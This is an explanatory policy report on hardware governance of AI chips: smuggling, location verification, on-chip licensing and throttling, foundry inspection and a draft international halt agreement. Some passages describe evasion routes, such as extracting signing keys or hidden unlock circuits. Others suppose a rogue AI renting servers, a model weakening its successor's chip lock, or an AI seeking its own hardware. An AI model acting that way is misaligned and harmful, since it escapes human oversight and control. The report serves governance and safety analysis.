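Smugglers usually start with a legal sale. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, that is about 33,000 chips.

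The Chip Security Act covers accelerators powerful enough to fall under existing export controls, and computers containing them. The version its sponsors introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on these products. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, and the department would study further safeguards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

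A company could provide the required "mechanism" through inspections of its customers' sites, signed statements about where the chips are, or a signal from each chip when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Signed statements are a weak safeguard against shell companies, which already lie about their customers. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* likewise describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Negotiators had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final deadlines could still differ from those of 2025.

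Even the strictest option would only locate a chip. The Act gives nobody a way to switch off a chip that is found in the wrong country, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out.

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. The round trip sets a limit on the distance:

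maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from the island of Hainan in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there or in Beijing, which is even farther away. Landmarks in other cities can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum possible distance from each one.

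A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so tampering with the timing only makes the chip look farther away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this timing method is therefore harder to spoof than GPS, though much less precise. High precision isn't necessary to tell Malaysia from China, but it matters more near a border. A slow reply proves very little, since a congested network or an indirect cable route can also cause it.

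For smugglers, the signature is a more promising target than the timing. If they extracted a chip's secret key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. They could also keep the chip offline, though this is inconvenient for a business that rents out computing power. When a chip doesn't respond, officials have reason to investigate only if they know that it exists and who should have it, so IAPS also recommends a central registry. IAPS estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

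Timing also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using it as a first check, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. A visit is safer, because a smuggler could fake the video with AI.

None of these checks reveals what a chip is computing. A rogue AI system renting servers in an approved data centre would pass them, and so would a developer using properly registered chips to train a successor.

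### Whether the companies can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, Newsroom America reports.

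Nvidia's own products support Foster's recollection, which wouldn't settle the matter alone because he wants the bill to pass. In December 2025 the company was developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive faced questions from senators, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as in the imaginary cluster at the start of this report.

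The association's stronger point is that nobody has tested such a system on millions of chips against determined smugglers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, calls the demand for validation at global scale a Catch-22, because the companies demanding it oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. That's a fair reply to a demand for proof before any deployment, but it doesn't show that the system will work. Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose to install it, and smugglers have every reason not to.

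Security is another concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the plan with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the device in 1994, and it was never widely adopted. The comparison suits a function that lets someone else stop the chip, but it fits a location check poorly, because the chip only has to sign a number and doesn't have to reveal any data. Buyers may not trust that distinction, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors.

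### Counters, licences and speed limits

Foster plans to introduce a tougher bill next year under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. Such a requirement belongs to a wider family of on-chip mechanisms, most of which are much less developed than location checks:

| Mechanism | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Limit how far away a chip can be | Software in use on some Nvidia chips |
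| Usage report | Count operations and data transfers | Basic counters exist, secure ones need research |
| Expiring licence | Stop the chip unless somebody renews its permission | Detailed design on paper |
| Performance limit | Slow the chip on command | Tested in simulation |
| Networking limit | Restrict fast links to a fixed group of chips | Proposal |

Usage reports would let a regulator compare a developer's declared training runs with what its chips did. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that these counters exist for debugging and that software can access them through the firmware. A more secure design would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure and route all the chip's traffic through it. This design would give an attacker a single target, and nobody has published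 how much it would slow the chip.

A licence works without a trustworthy report. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an accelerator. Each one controls some essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that directs data. It works in the following steps:

1. When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero, and its piece of logic won't run.
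2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs that number with its private key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the logic stops when none is left.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A stolen chip stops working when nobody renews its licence, so the authority doesn't have to find it or send it a signal. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

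The private keys are a more attractive target. A thief who copied them could license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable all the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

Stopping a chip completely is also a drastic response to a suspicion. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing the chip by restricting its memory system. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and reduced various resources to as little as an eighth of normal. Cutting the capacity of a shared on-chip memory slowed prompt reading by up to 80% but hardly affected how fast the chip wrote an answer. Making that memory respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. A supervisor could therefore slow one kind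 of work more than another. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or 80 microseconds at a billion cycles per second.

Ma and Forzani designed this for cases where the AI itself is the danger. Even a model with full control of the chip's software couldn't remove the limit, because no software can access it. But something must first recognise that the model is misbehaving, and they leave that problem to others.

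A limit on networking between chips would mainly restrict training. If a chip could exchange data quickly with only a few hundred others, a buyer could run finished models but would struggle to combine 100,000 chips for one training run. The limit would do little to restrict an AI workforce made up of many separate copies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Older chips without any lock would remain in use during those five and a half to eight years. Forethought's example of a software explosion lasted 17 months. If anything like that happens soon, governments will have to work with the chips that already exist.

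### When the developer designs the chip

All these proposals become harder to enforce when an AI developer designs its own chips. Nvidia's customers can't choose what Nvidia builds into a GPU, so they don't control a lock built into it. OpenAI designs, owns and uses Jalapeño, so if a government required a usage counter in the chip, OpenAI's engineers would design the circuit that counts OpenAI's usage. The Chip Security Act wouldn't apply to Jalapeños shipped from Taiwan to Texas, and if OpenAI exported some to another country, it would be responsible for tracking its own chips.

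A model that helps design its successor's hardware could in principle also weaken the lock. Ma and Forzani assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip's hardware. That is reasonable for a model running on a finished A100, but OpenAI's models have already rewritten circuits that went into a manufactured chip. The cores they redesigned in OpenAI's tests include Ibex, the processor inside OpenTitan, which researchers have recommended as a basis for the guarantee processor. There is no evidence that any model has weakened a lock this way, but inspectors would have to check the circuit whether a person or a model designed it.

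Inspectors could start with the design files. Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout to confirm that every path for data and calculation passes through several security blocks. Software can then prove that a later version behaves like the approved one, which would save inspectors much of the work when designers revise a chip within days, as Architect Labs says its system can. The main weakness is that inspectors must understand the first version thoroughly. A hidden circuit might unlock the chip when it receives a particular 128-bit number. Testing every possible number at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, so inspectors would have to find the circuit by analysing the design. Companies would also be reluctant to show their most valuable files to an outside body.

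A chip could be altered during manufacturing even if its design file is sound, so the next check should be at the foundry. TSMC is independent of the AI developer, though it has an interest in keeping a large customer. Inspectors could compare the approved files with those used to make the masks, count the wafers, and take apart a random sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits. If one chip in 100 had been altered, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered chip, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. But taking apart a 3-nanometre chip destroys it, and comparing billions of transistors is slow. Some changes, such as a different chemical treatment of a few transistors, may not show in the images.

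At the data centre, inspectors could match each chip's identity against the foundry's list and compare its reported work with the electricity it used. For a custom chip, that comparison depends partly on the developer's word, because the designer may be the only one who knows how much computing the chip does per joule. Nvidia's many customers can measure this for its GPUs. If the developer of a custom chip declared half the true efficiency, inspectors would estimate half the true amount of computing. Inspectors also can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation by electricity use alone, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a test based on electricity use raises false alarms. Inspections are also limited to the data centres that inspectors know about.

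Putting the lock in a component that the AI developer doesn't design might avoid some of these difficulties. Petrie mentions the logic layer of a high-bandwidth memory stack as a place for security blocks, mainly because it is hard for an attacker to reach. For custom chips, this would also let a government check three memory companies instead of every chip designer, since those three make nearly all of this memory and most large AI chips need it. Chips with their model etched into the circuits, like those from Taalas, might avoid the lock by using a different kind of memory.

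No combination of checks would be completely secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a lower standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, which requires only that tampering leave evidence. That would deter a large company or a government with a reputation to lose, but not someone who needs to cheat only once.

### A draft agreement to halt advanced AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would use inspections to help stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until superintelligence can be developed safely. The draft assumes that the members don't trust one another, so most of it concerns verification.

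The proposed agreement's central rule is a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. Members would have to register any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so anyone who stayed below the registration limit would find it hard to break the training limit quickly.

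Inspectors would follow new AI chips from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a registered data centre, and would watch for factories outside the system. The draft would let members keep making chips under this supervision. If a coalition did decide to close fabs, it could verify the closures by checking the fabs' electricity use, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists as a monitoring method. A leading fab uses so much power that it couldn't easily run in secret if inspectors could read its meter.

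The draft also restricts research on algorithms, better ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs, because progress in these areas would undermine its other limits. The registration limit is set in terms of computing power, so if chips improved tenfold, two new ones could replace the 16 permitted H100s and would be easier to hide and to supply with electricity. Better algorithms would weaken the training limit directly. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a permitted training run could match GPT-4's within three years.

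The agreement would restrict the hardware loops at several points. OpenAI could not legally have its models design a more efficient Jalapeño chip, and inspectors at a foundry would notice an unapproved accelerator. Robots could still help build a fab, but its chips would go to monitored sites where their owners couldn't use them to train a much stronger model. An AI system seeking its own hardware would also find fewer large unsupervised clusters.

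The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Engineers use the same methods to shrink a multiplier in a phone chip as in an AI accelerator, and they need only computers and chip-design software. Inspectors could miss the work while it exists only as files. They would have a better chance of catching it at tape-out, when the designers have to send the finished design to one of a few advanced foundries. Enforcing the ban on chip-design research would therefore depend heavily on monitoring production.

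### Objections to the agreement

A halt would forgo whatever benefits better AI and chips would have brought. The institute answers that people could keep using current, safe AI applications, and that the halt would end once development could continue safely. That addresses existing benefits but not future ones. A ban on efficiency gains like Jalapeño's would also make ordinary uses of AI more expensive. Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

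Secret factories are less of a threat at the leading edge, where a fab needs EUV machines from ASML and suppliers in many countries. Older technology is a more serious problem for this agreement than for competition between companies. About 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the agreement's training limit, in a year. In its first month, the small 65-nanometre fab described earlier would make more than enough chips to match them. If one Jalapeño does about as much arithmetic as an H100, enough old chips to replace 80 H100s would draw roughly a megawatt, no more than an ordinary factory. A government would still have to connect thousands of slow chips and write software for them, but it could probably manage that.

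Another objection is that a body able to decide which clusters may run, and perhaps switch off the others, would have great power over companies and countries. The draft binds its leading members to the same limits, and licences that need several governments' approval would prevent any one government from acting alone. However, if two countries led the coalition and agreed with each other, smaller members would have little protection. The leaders would also have the most advanced AI when progress stopped, so a halt could preserve their advantage.

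Countries may therefore prefer to stay out, particularly if they expect to gain from continuing while others stop. Members would refuse to supply outsiders with AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which would matter a great deal as long as nearly all advanced production depends on a few companies. If an outsider were still close to building superintelligence, the draft allows stronger measures, from sanctions to disabling its facilities by force. These measures might deter some countries, but they would also risk war.

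The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. It believes the draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but that advances in AI could make it less so. Hardware controls face a similar deadline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for such controls for about as long as it would take to develop secure mechanisms. Governments that wanted the option later would have to start funding the research before agreeing on a treaty.
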